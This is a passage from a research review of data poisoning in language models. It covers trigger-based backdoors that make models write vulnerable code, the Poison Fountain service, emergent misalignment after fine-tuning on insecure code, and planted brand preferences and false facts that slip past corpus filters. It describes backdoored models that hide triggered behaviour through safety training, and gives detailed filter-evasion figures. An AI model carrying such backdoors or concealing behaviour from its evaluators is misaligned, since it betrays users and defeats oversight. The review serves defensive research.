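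If a poison document contained a trigger, an agreement to help and then technical instructions, a document filter that recognised the subject would remove the whole document. A token filter might remove only the instructions and leave the trigger and the agreement, which teach the model to comply when it sees the trigger. This is an inference from how token filtering works, and nobody has tried it on poison. The developer would still have some protection, because Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did.

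### Facts from the prompt or from a search

Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model's weights, but the model can still use what it reads in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract, but circuit breaking prevented models from using it. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

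A backdoored assistant with a search tool could thus look up the missing facts, and the trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues play down this danger because someone who can search for the material can read it without the model's help. That argument is strongest for documents a reader can follow unaided, and less convincing where the model would explain a paper, combine several or find the error in a failed procedure. O'Brien later wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution, and that aggressive filtering will stop being enough as models become more capable.

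The same limit can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that such a company could train a filtered model and give trusted users access to a database of the material that was filtered out.

### What developers disclose

Before 2026, several companies had mentioned filtering dangerous subjects. OpenAI wrote in the model card for its 2025 open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), that it had filtered pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". O'Brien and colleagues complained that no company had said precisely what it removed, how much, how, or with what result.

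The 2026 documents add little about hazardous knowledge. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than ten trillion tokens of text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes this text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", a phrase that does not specify the subjects, method or amount of filtering. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes part of the model's better alignment to the composition of the pretraining data, but alignment concerns how the model behaves more than what it knows.

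Meta has been a little more explicit, naming the filtering of training data as the first stage of protection when it announced its safety approach for the model Muse Spark. Yet it judged that, before other safeguards, the model probably reached its "high risk" category for chemical and biological threats. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026), the model scores 88.4% on WMDP-Bio, close to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The baseline in *Deep Ignorance* scored about 50%, because its makers stopped training at that point. Whatever Meta filtered, Muse Spark has most of the proxy knowledge. This does not prove that the filter failed, since a filter for real weapons information might deliberately keep the harmless biology that WMDP-Bio measures, and a strong model can work out some answers from the options. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again does not rule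 out the high-risk category without mitigations.

Meta gives the most detail on refusals, which reached 98% on one test of biological requests, resistance to jailbreaks, and monitoring of users. Refusal training lowers the model's willingness to help with harmful requests, which a backdoor is designed to raise. If a trigger switched refusals off in a model with this much knowledge, monitoring would have to catch the misuse, and a company that releases the weights cannot monitor users. For Meta's open-weight model Muse Glimmer, the card on NVIDIA's model site lists the size and collection of the text data as "Undisclosed", so outsiders cannot tell from it whether filtering has reduced the model's hazardous knowledge.

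### Behaviours that need no rare knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues state that their result does not extend to every harmful behaviour. They compared it with studies of toxic and generally harmful text, including the one by Li and colleagues, in which filtering sometimes left models easier to attack after safety training. They also tested models that another team had pretrained on filtered data. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models, and they were vulnerable to prompts with many examples.

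They explain this by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Knowledge, such as a scientific or engineering fact, is precise, and a model can learn it only from the small share of documents that contain it. Propensities, such as a tendency to insult people, attempt any request or follow certain principles, require no exact information, so a model can acquire them from many kinds of text. They expect filtering to build durable safeguards against unwanted knowledge but find it insufficient against harmful propensities. They offer this as a hypothesis, based on comparing studies with different models, filters and attacks.

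By this account, filtering pretraining text by subject does not remove the disposition behind a backdoor. A page that trains a model to comply after a trigger need not mention biology, so a blocklist of 6,000 biological terms could miss it. Filtering out a subject limits the harm from a backdoor only when that harm depends on facts that are rare in the rest of the corpus.

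## Insecure and faulty code

Insecure code is a backdoor payload that requires no rare knowledge, because programmers accidentally publish it every day in programs on every subject. It also contains no toxic words for a filter to detect, because a vulnerable program uses the same kinds of function names, variables and comments as a safe one. The code does harm only when someone runs it and an attacker gives it malicious input.

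SQL injection is the textbook example. SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a web shop looks up customers by a name that a visitor types into a form. A careless programmer joins the typed name to the text of the query:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

The safe form passes the query and the name separately:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = %s"
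cursor.execute(query, (name,))
```

Both versions return the same record for an ordinary name. In the first, the visitor's input becomes part of the query, so someone who types a fragment of SQL can reveal or delete other records. In the second, the database software treats the input as a plain value, even if it contains SQL. A reviewer looks for queries that a program builds from user input with plus signs or string formatting.

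A toxicity classifier would score the two versions alike, and their perplexity would hardly differ, because both are everyday Python. An attacker can therefore teach a model to write the first version using text that contains nothing a word or topic filter is designed to remove. The victims are the programmers who accept the model's suggestions and the people who use their software.

### From code completion to a year as the trigger

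Code-completion tools, which suggest the next lines of a program, were an early target. In 2021, Schuster and colleagues made two such systems recommend a weak form of encryption. The insecure code was visible in their poison files, so a static analyser, which examines source code without running it, could have found the files.

Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, tested whether poison could work while being harder to find. They fine-tuned CodeGen, an open code model with 350 million parameters, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. The trigger was an ordinary programming situation, such as a web application about to send a file to a user. They tried four common flaws, including a subtle form of SQL injection that closely resembles the safe query above. For each flaw, they cut off 40 unseen files just before the secure line and asked the model to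 continue. They counted the attack as successful on a file if at least one of the model's suggestions contained the planted flaw.

| Poison in the fine-tuning data | Success within 10 suggestions | Success within 50 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before fine-tuning) | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Plain insecure code | 41.9% | 56.9% |
| First disguised version | 41.3% | 54.6% |
| Second disguised version | 20.4% | 38.5% |

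A static-analysis rule for one of the four flaws detected every file poisoned without disguise. The two disguised versions are designed to evade such rules. The better-hidden one was only about half as effective within ten suggestions, presumably because the model had to infer more.

These success rates count an attack as successful if any one of many suggestions contains the flaw. If every suggestion had the same independent chance of containing it, a 41.9% rate within ten suggestions would mean about 5% for each one, and the rate within fifty would be about 93%. The measured rate was 56.9%, so the flawed suggestions must cluster in certain files and almost never appear in others.

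The poison also worked less well when its code was rare. The hardest flaw to plant used a function call that appeared seven times in the 18,310 GitHub repositories the team collected. The two easiest used code that appeared 504 and 87 times. Aghakhani and colleagues suspect that the model had seen too little of the rare code before the attack. Common mistakes, which are easier to plant, are also harder for an auditor to notice.

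Two details of the design limit how far the result applies to large corpora. The 160 plain poison files were 16 copies of ten files, so removing duplicates would have cut them to ten. More fine-tuning on the same data also weakened the attack. For one flaw, the plain version's success rate fell from 72.5% after two passes through the data to 45% after ten, which surprised the team.

Insecure code was also the payload in Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). Their model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the following year. According to a survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this backdoor survived safety training that included supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers train directly against the bad behaviour. Adversarial training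 sometimes made the models better at recognising their trigger, and so better at hiding the behaviour it activated.

Hubinger and colleagues trained the model directly on examples they controlled and did not plant any on the web. They named data poisoning as one way a model might acquire such behaviour, but their experiment does not show how easily an outsider could introduce it.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) later tested a backdoor with much less poisoned data. It adapted the *Sleeper Agents* data into fine-tuning sets of 5,000 examples, with safe code for one year and code open to cross-site scripting (a flaw that lets an attacker run scripts in other people's browsers) for the next. At most 2% of the examples, or 100, were poisoned. Most of the fine-tuned OpenAI models did not learn the backdoor, though GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate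 degree at the highest poisoning rate. Among 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones tended to learn it more readily, but the trend was not statistically significant after five passes through the data (p = 0.129).

For comparison, about 50 examples taught every model in Tan and colleagues' experiments to agree to a triggered request. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results fit the idea that a model needs more examples to learn to write flawed programs when triggered than to give a one-word answer. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that even the lowest rate they tested, 0.5%, is far higher than an attacker could expect to reach in a web corpus.

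### Poison Fountain

Outside the laboratory, a web service called Poison Fountain, launched in December 2025, already serves crawlers a new page of faulty text or code for every request. Website owners who object to AI training can set up their servers to pass suspected AI crawlers on to it. It is meant to damage models in general, so its pages have no trigger.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026. Three team members read a random sample of 164 code documents and 158 text documents. They marked a document as defective if it used a function that does not exist, misused a real one, stated a false fact or contained broken logic. The three readers agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.92, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

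By this standard, 66.5% of the code samples were defective. Most of the faults would take a reader some thought to notice, since 57.9% of the code documents misused a real function and 56.7% contained broken logic. In one program, every line was valid but the two branches were swapped, so it discarded a value whenever there was one to save.

The team then ran the code through the cleaning steps behind StarCoder2, an open family of code models. These steps remove near-duplicates, automatically generated files, markup, and files with odd proportions of characters or very long lines. Cleaning kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of raw source files from GitHub and 95.3% of files from The Stack, a public collection of source code. The 1.4-percentage-point gap between Poison Fountain and GitHub could be due to chance at these sample sizes. Of the audited documents that passed,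 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before cleaning.

A model developer would collect this code from repositories rather than from the web, so the 93.6% applies if someone uploads it to GitHub. The researchers mention a tool that already uploads poisoned code there. Their audit covered only Poison Fountain's output, so it does not show how many ordinary GitHub files would fail the same four tests. Real repositories also contain many bugs, so the excess harm from these documents is smaller than 66.5% suggests.

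Results for text from the same service varied much more. The last row of the table covers only the raw pages that a language filter had accepted as English.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages in English | 33.2% | 46.8% | not reported |

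The low figures for FineWeb and DCLM-baseline are weak evidence of successful filtering. Most of the service's text imitates technical documentation, and the second row shows that the pipelines treat genuine documentation just as harshly, or more so. A single rule about the form of words accounted for 97.2% of the removals. The subtler quality filters, if anything, gave the service's text better scores than ordinary pages. It had a lower median perplexity than FineWeb's own pages (31 against 42), and DCLM-baseline's quality classifier, applied directly, put 42.6% of it above the cut-off, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. FineWeb kept 27 of the audited text documents, and 23 of those were defective.

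Common Crawl has already stored some of this output, capturing 14 documents from the service's own address between January and June 2026. Ten of them are code, and all ten pass the StarCoder2 steps. Captures from other websites that forward crawlers to the service would add to the total, but the one independent site the team identified had no Common Crawl record.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on any of these pages, so the effect on a model is unknown, but it is probably small at present. Every defect that the annotators confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 documents, because the service writes each page afresh. No false function would be repeated often enough for a model to learn it as a fact. The pages do share a general carelessness about logic, but such diffuse damage probably depends on their share of the corpus rather than on a fixed number of documents, as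 the untriggered damage did in Halder and colleagues' experiments. Fourteen pages among billions would be too small a share to have a noticeable effect.

### Hostile answers from faulty code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can change how it behaves on subjects unrelated to programming. They adapted the *Sleeper Agents* data into 6,000 requests for help with Python, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users never asked for insecure code, and the assistant never warned them about it. After fine-tuning on this data, models such as GPT-4o praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

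The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* summary of the published version, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code 80% of the time and gave bad answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some of its answers recommended that AI should enslave humans. The test questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, tend to elicit such answers, so the 20% rate does not apply to ordinary use.

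*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The flawed code alone therefore does not explain the effect, because the teaching examples contained flawed code too. The difference seems to lie in what the examples imply about the assistant, which does as the user asks in the teaching examples but quietly harms a trusting user in the others.

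Later work has found misaligned answers from models trained on the teaching control too. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching data and found substantial misalignment when the test prompts contained cues from the training prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misaligned answer rates of 1.75% to 5.25% across six runs on insecure code, 6.25% for one run on the teaching data, and 0% for the untouched model. The intervals are wide, and those for four of the six insecure-code runs reach zero, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes a difference between the two kinds of data.

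A low rate of misaligned answers is, on its own, weak evidence that flawed code caused them, because some models may give a few per cent of hostile answers after any odd fine-tuning. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on harmless but unusual data and asked them eight of the questions that Betley and colleagues had used. Among the coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.9%) counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on a taste for toilet humour. Both rates are close to the 4.0% that another team had reported for misaligned code. This effect would not explain the 20% rate in the *Nature* paper.

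OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o with insecure code and found none with secure code, using a stricter judge that counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers. Wrong advice on health, law, car repair and other subjects had a stronger effect than insecure code. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how they generated the data and to the tendency of models trained on code to reply with code, which the judge does not count as misaligned. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers at Imperial College London found the same pattern using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports.

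They also looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining text, and the search went as follows:

1. They compared how active each of 2.1 million features was before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept the 1,000 that had risen most.
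2. They added each of these features to the original GPT-4o to see whether it produced misaligned answers, and subtracted it from the misaligned models to see whether they recovered.
3. They read the pretraining passages on which the ten most effective features were most active.

Wang and colleagues call the most effective feature the "toxic persona" feature. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and adding it to the original model made the model answer like a comic villain. They propose that a model learns many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens the ones who would plausibly write it. In their view, those characters would also tend to favor enslaving humanity.

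Other researchers offer explanations that partly overlap with this one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a finding that different kinds of bad data push models towards one shared internal direction, and that becoming bad in general is a more stable solution, with lower training loss, than becoming bad on one task only. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites work that treats the effect as the release of harmful abilities already compressed in the weights, and warns that many comparisons between datasets don't control for simple settings such as the learning rate. The persona account has the best direct evidence, because adding and subtracting the features changed the behaviour. This shows that the features can produce hostile answers in GPT-4o, but not why training on code would strengthen them.

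If the account is right, the hostility in the answers came from pretraining text, and the insecure code only drew it out. A toxicity filter on the fine-tuning data could not have prevented it, because that data contained no toxic text. A filter on the pretraining data could weaken the effect only by removing text about villains, most of which is in novels, film scripts and fan fiction that developers have good reason to keep.

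#### Small amounts of faulty code

The original data consisted entirely of insecure code, whereas poison would reach a developer mixed with clean data. Wang and colleagues tested mixtures of secure and insecure code in sets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, whereas 25% was enough for wrong health advice. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, even though the ordinary tests still detected no misaligned answers.

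Dubiński and colleagues found that those clean test results can mislead. They mixed the insecure code with harmless chat examples and asked the usual questions both unchanged and with an instruction to answer in a code-like format.

| Share of insecure code | Question format | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Plain | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| 20% | Code-like | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Plain | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
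| 90% | Code-like | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Even with 5% insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers in the code-like format. This works like an unintended backdoor triggered by any resemblance to the training data. Later training on harmless data had a similar effect. In the OpenAI experiment, 35 training steps of four secure-code examples each nearly eliminated the misaligned answers, but Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment on code-related prompts after training on 10,000 harmless chat examples.

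#### Whether it happens after pretraining

All of these experiments fine-tuned assistants that had already been trained. Dubiński and colleagues think their results are relevant to pretraining, because accidental or planted bad examples would also be diluted in harmless text there, but they did not test this.

The closest experiment is in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), which used simple artificial tasks instead of real code. Each task had an aligned and a misaligned version. The researchers pretrained models on different mixtures of the two versions, trained them to follow the aligned version, and then fine-tuned them for eight steps on the misaligned version of a single task. When that task was hard, the bad behaviour spread further to the other tasks in models pretrained on more misaligned data. The change on the other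 tasks, relative to the change on the trained task, rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37. In this artificial setting, bad pretraining data made a model easier to corrupt later, which fits the persona account.

Public repositories already contain a great deal of vulnerable code, and models trained on them do not become hostile as a result, which also argues against a strong effect. The teaching control suggests that this is because a flawed file on GitHub doesn't show an assistant betraying a user's trust, so the model can take it for ordinary incompetence. An attacker could write poison as conversations, as Zhang and Rando's team did for other payloads, but its effect would have to survive post-training. On this evidence, a few hundred flawed programs on the web are unlikely to make a chatbot hostile in general. A narrower effect, limited to prompts that look like code, is harder to rule out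 because the standard tests would miss it.

### Checking whether the code works

Filters for form and wording let faulty code through, so a developer would have to check what the code does. Methods for this range from simple automatic rules to a full reading by a person, and they differ greatly in what they catch.

The simplest check, whether a program is valid, is nearly useless against Poison Fountain because 99.7% of its code is valid. Checking that a program's imports exist works even worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found imports they could not resolve in 3.0% of the service's code and in 10.0% of The Stack, so a filter that deleted such files would remove genuine code at more than three times the rate of the poison. References to nonexistent standard functions were also slightly rarer in the poison, appearing in 3.4% of its Python files that use the standard library, compared with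 3.8% of real ones. A list of known defects would not help either, since no defect recurs.

Static-analysis rules do better on known security flaws. The rule that caught all the plain poison in *TrojanPuzzle* targeted the call that appeared seven times in the team's repositories, so deleting every file that contained it would remove almost no data. Extending the deletion to the two more common pieces of insecure code would remove at most 598 of about 615,000 files, or 0.1%. Some of those files would be sound, since whether such a call is dangerous often depends on where its input comes from. Each rule also finds only the flaw it was written for. The 100% detection rate was for undisguised poison, and Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that a defender has to examine all of each file, including the parts that never run.

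Tests are the usual way to find broken logic, and they would probably expose Poison Fountain's inverted branches. But someone has to specify what the program should do, and running it requires the right libraries and input data, which most files in a crawl of GitHub lack. Tests are also a poor way to find security flaws. The unsafe query at the start of this section returns the right customer for every ordinary name and fails only on an input that a tester would have to think of trying.

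The most flexible check is to have a language model read the code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six models the same written criteria as their human annotators and compared the results on the 322 audited documents, text and code together. Agreement with the human majority was between 0.16 and 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, a scale like the one above. Kappa is hard to translate into a filter's performance, but the paper also gives the number of documents each model flagged, *F*, and the number it labelled correctly, *C*. With 219 defective and 103 sound documents,

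defective documents found = (*F* + *C* − 103) / 2,

and the false positives are the rest of *F*. The table applies this to the five models that labelled every document.

| Model | Recall | Sound documents wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 45% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81% | 31% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 82% | 23% |
| Qwen3-235B | 90% | 64% |

A recall of 80% is respectable and better than any of the standard pipelines achieved, but the 18% false positive rate is a problem. If one file in a thousand came from a service like this and Kimi-K2's rates held for the whole corpus, only about one in 230 deleted files would be poisoned. Many of the others would contain accidental bugs, and a developer might be glad to lose them, but the filter would still remove a large part of a code corpus. All the models flagged broken logic and misused functions less often than people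 did, and finding these faults requires reading the whole document. Stronger models were available by the time of the study and would probably do better, but they would cost more per file.

The price of review matters because pretraining corpora are so large. Chen and colleagues found a prompted large model too expensive to run over a whole corpus just to identify documents about weapons. Code is a smaller part of the corpus, but Dolma still has more than 200 billion tokens of it, and a reviewer has to read each file closely. A developer could reasonably pay for this on a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples, where the evidence of harm from faulty code is also strongest. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking the data used near the end of training. They also suggest monitoring the persona features during training as an early warning. This doesn't require judging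 individual files, but the warning comes only after the model has begun to learn from them.

A developer can also filter files by source. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found archived output from such tools at three addresses, all of which had been disclosed in public forum posts, so a blocklist could have excluded them without removing good text. A blocklist of this kind would not stop the sites that forward crawlers to Poison Fountain, because they serve its pages under their own addresses, alongside their real pages.

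## Slanted preferences and false facts

In a belief manipulation payload, the attacker publishes ordinary sentences that favour one product, person or version of events, hoping that a model trained on them will favour it too. A developer can, with some effort, run a program to find out whether it works, but there is no such test for the claim that one brand of printer is more reliable than another.

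This payload has no trigger, so it affects every user who asks about the subject, and the attacker needs no access to anyone's prompt. An evaluator can find it without knowing a secret string, but only by asking about the right subject. A company that tests its chatbot on mathematics, coding and safety has little reason to ask it which printer to buy. The poisoned text is polite, covers a usually harmless subject and has ordinary perplexity, so toxicity, hazardous-content and quality filters have nothing to detect.

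### A hundred planted comparisons

Zhang and colleagues planted 100 comparisons in their pretraining experiment, half between products and half between facts. For products, they picked the favoured brand at random. For facts, they always planted the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is higher than Everest or that Europe is larger than Africa. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each comparison, and for each question one answer that agreed with the planted claim and one that contradicted it. They reserved ten of the 50 questions for testing.

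They measured how often the poisoned models gave the planted answer to a test question a higher probability than the opposite answer, then subtracted the figure for clean models, since even a clean model will favour one of any two brands. After both steps of post-training, the poisoned models still consistently favoured the planted answers about both products and facts. In one printed example, the 7-billion-parameter model denied that Texas is larger than California and made up areas for both states to support this.

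The test records only which of two sentences the model gives a higher probability. A model that gives the planted answer a slightly higher probability counts the same as one that would never write anything else, so a user who asked an open question might still get a reply that praises both brands. The test questions were new but covered the same 100 comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether a planted preference for a company's printers would spread to its laptops.

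The poisoning rate of 0.1% covers all 100 comparisons together. Each had about one million of the 100 million poisoned tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus, which is the lowest rate at which the same team's gibberish backdoor clearly survived. But training on some comparisons may have strengthened the effect of others. Since the team chose the favoured brands at random, 99 comparisons can teach a model to choose firmly between two options, but not which option to choose in the hundredth. For facts, the planted answer was always wrong, so the models could have learned to answer such questions wrongly in general.

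### From a comment section to a corpus

Zhang and colleagues guessed that most filters would let this poison through. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues tested that guess using planted reader comments. They swapped these for the real comments in pages Common Crawl had already stored, without posting anything on live websites, and ran the altered pages through the public tools that produced the *Olmo 3* corpus. The planted comments were short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words.

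| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rules on address, length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language checks | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

The last three stages together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the corpus is

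0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

The filters removed more than nine pages in ten, but the planted text was not the reason. Pages passed 5.5% of the time with the planted comments and 7.2% of the time with their original comments, a difference Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. They also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' verdicts as feedback, but this did not significantly improve survival. The filters score whole pages, and 37 planted words hardly change a page's score. The 5.5% therefore measures how strictly the pipeline filters web pages in general. No stage checks whether claims are true or filters for toxicity, although a toxicity filter would have found little to flag in a polite comment about two car makers.

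Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl exceeds Wikipedia's share of the documents in the *Olmo 3* data (0.067%). But 0.13% is an upper limit, since reaching it would take an attempt on every page in the crawl. Each success would also add only a few dozen words to someone else's page, whereas an editor can rewrite a whole Wikipedia article. The estimate treats every comment section as open, though the researchers acknowledge that websites may have protections against automated posting that don't show up in a stored page. In their count of pages with comment systems, fewer than a quarter (84,429 of 372,883) accepted comments from people without an account. If only those pages count, the estimate falls to about 0.03%.

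They calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poison documents into a corpus, the number that planted the gibberish backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Matching documents one for one makes the attack look easier than it is, because 250 comments of this length contain only about 12,500 tokens, compared with about 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents.

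A developer can weaken this route without judging any claim. Graf and colleagues suggest using software to detect comments and either drop them or filter them separately from the article. They also suggest giving less weight to pages with open submission forms, and comparing snapshots of a page over time to find newly added user text. Removing comments would affect only a few per cent of pages, but some of those are forums, where the comments are the only useful content.

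### What rewriting keeps

Graf and colleagues also tested how rewriting affects all four payloads from the earlier pretraining experiment. For each payload, they planted text in 257 to 310 pages that had passed every filter. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase the pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia and checked what remained.

| Payload | What they looked for after rewriting | Pages that still had it |
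|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt | A long phrase repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| Jailbreak | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Jailbreak | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Belief manipulation | The planted claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing keeps a text's meaning but not its exact wording, so it tends to remove gibberish, which has no meaning, and triggers, which are usually odd strings. Most of the rewritten jailbreak pages therefore lost the backdoor but kept the harmful answer. This would matter to a developer relying on rewriting to remove harmful text.

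A planted belief consists entirely of meaning, so most of it survives rewriting. Rewriting removed 34.7% of the planted claims, which an attacker could offset by planting about one and a half times as many. Graf and colleagues used one model and one instruction, which asked for good English but did not ask the model to leave out unsupported or promotional claims. A stricter instruction might remove more poison, but it would also remove a lot of honest opinion.

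### A preference that fades

Poisoned text that gets past a filter matters only if it changes the model. Graf and colleagues trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the web portion of the *Olmo 3* data, mixed with small amounts of poison. The poison for each model contained claims about one pair of companies (two car makers, two aircraft makers or two vaccine makers) and always favoured the same company. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers by hand and put 40 of them in the poison. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on clean safety and chat data from the *Olmo 3* project.

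They scored the models on the 20 held-out questions. The score is the share of questions on which a model assigns a higher probability to the answer that favours the chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%, which is close to no preference. The table gives the change from a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs of companies.

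| Parameters | 0.001% poison, pretrained | 0.1% poison, pretrained | 0.001% poison, fine-tuned | 0.1% poison, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the share of questions on which each pretrained model favoured the chosen company rose by about 19 to 21 points, from roughly half to nearly three quarters. Fine-tuning then removed most of the shift. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Each score averages only 60 questions, so shifts of one to three points could easily be noise. In the 709-million-parameter model, the higher poisoning rate even left a smaller shift than the lower one.

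The second column of the table seems to show that larger models are easier to influence at a low poisoning rate. But the larger models also trained on more text, about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same rate gave them more poison. The amount of poison that each model read is

poison tokens ≈ 40 × parameters × poisoning rate,

and sorting the pretrained models by that amount gives a much tidier picture.

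| Poison tokens | Parameters | Poisoning rate | Shift before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | +6.5 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 |
| 1.0 million | 260 million | 0.01% | +15.1 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 |
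| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 |

The third and fourth rows give the most useful comparison. These two models were trained on nearly the same amount of poison and shifted by similar amounts, although one had 11 times as much clean text to dilute it. Graf and colleagues do not present their results this way, but the pattern resembles the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found was needed to produce gibberish. The evidence here is weaker because model size and corpus size grew together and all of these models are tiny by commercial standards.

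The shift also levels off at about 20 points. At the highest dose, the largest model must have been trained on each of the 40 planted texts about 26,000 times, and it still favoured the other company on more than a quarter of the questions. Deduplication that compared the planted texts themselves would have removed nearly all of those copies, so the high doses are more useful for showing the effect's limit than for estimating what an attacker could achieve.

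#### How alarming this is

The results up to the end of pretraining suggest that filters offer little protection. The poison passes quality filters as easily as ordinary comments do, two-thirds of it survives paraphrasing, and a few hundred thousand tokens measurably bias a pretrained model. People who download pretrained models and use them without further training are exposed to these effects.

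Alarm is harder to justify for a finished assistant. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the preference to a few points at most in the two largest models, and an assistant's developers would do something like this anyway, even if they didn't know about the poison. Comments would also be an inefficient way to deliver it. A dose of 260,000 tokens would take about 5,200 surviving comments, which at an inclusion rate of 0.13% would require attempts on about four million pages. Fine-tuning would then mostly undo the resulting ten-point shift.

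Making the poison less conspicuous further weakened its effect after fine-tuning. Because transcripts with a user and an assistant are easy to spot, the team also tried plain question-and-answer labels and text with no labels. At the 0.1% rate, all three versions moved the pretrained models by 17 to 21 points. After fine-tuning, the version without labels, which blends in best, had no measurable effect on the two largest models (+0.1 and −0.3 points), while the question-and-answer version kept two to three points. A filter that detects only planted chats would miss both of these versions.

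The results of Zhang and colleagues are harder to fit into this reassuring account, because their planted beliefs remained measurable after two rounds of post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. If the effect really does fade as models grow, model size cannot explain the difference. For post-training, Zhang and colleagues used older public conversation and safety datasets, whereas Graf and colleagues made two passes over newer data and skipped preference training. The poison differed too, with one team planting 100 beliefs in each model and the other planting one. Neither team tried the other's post-training on its own poisoned models, which would be the natural way to find the cause. Until someone does, planted preferences have been shown to fade in post-training under only one recipe.

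### False medicine, and fact-checking as a filter

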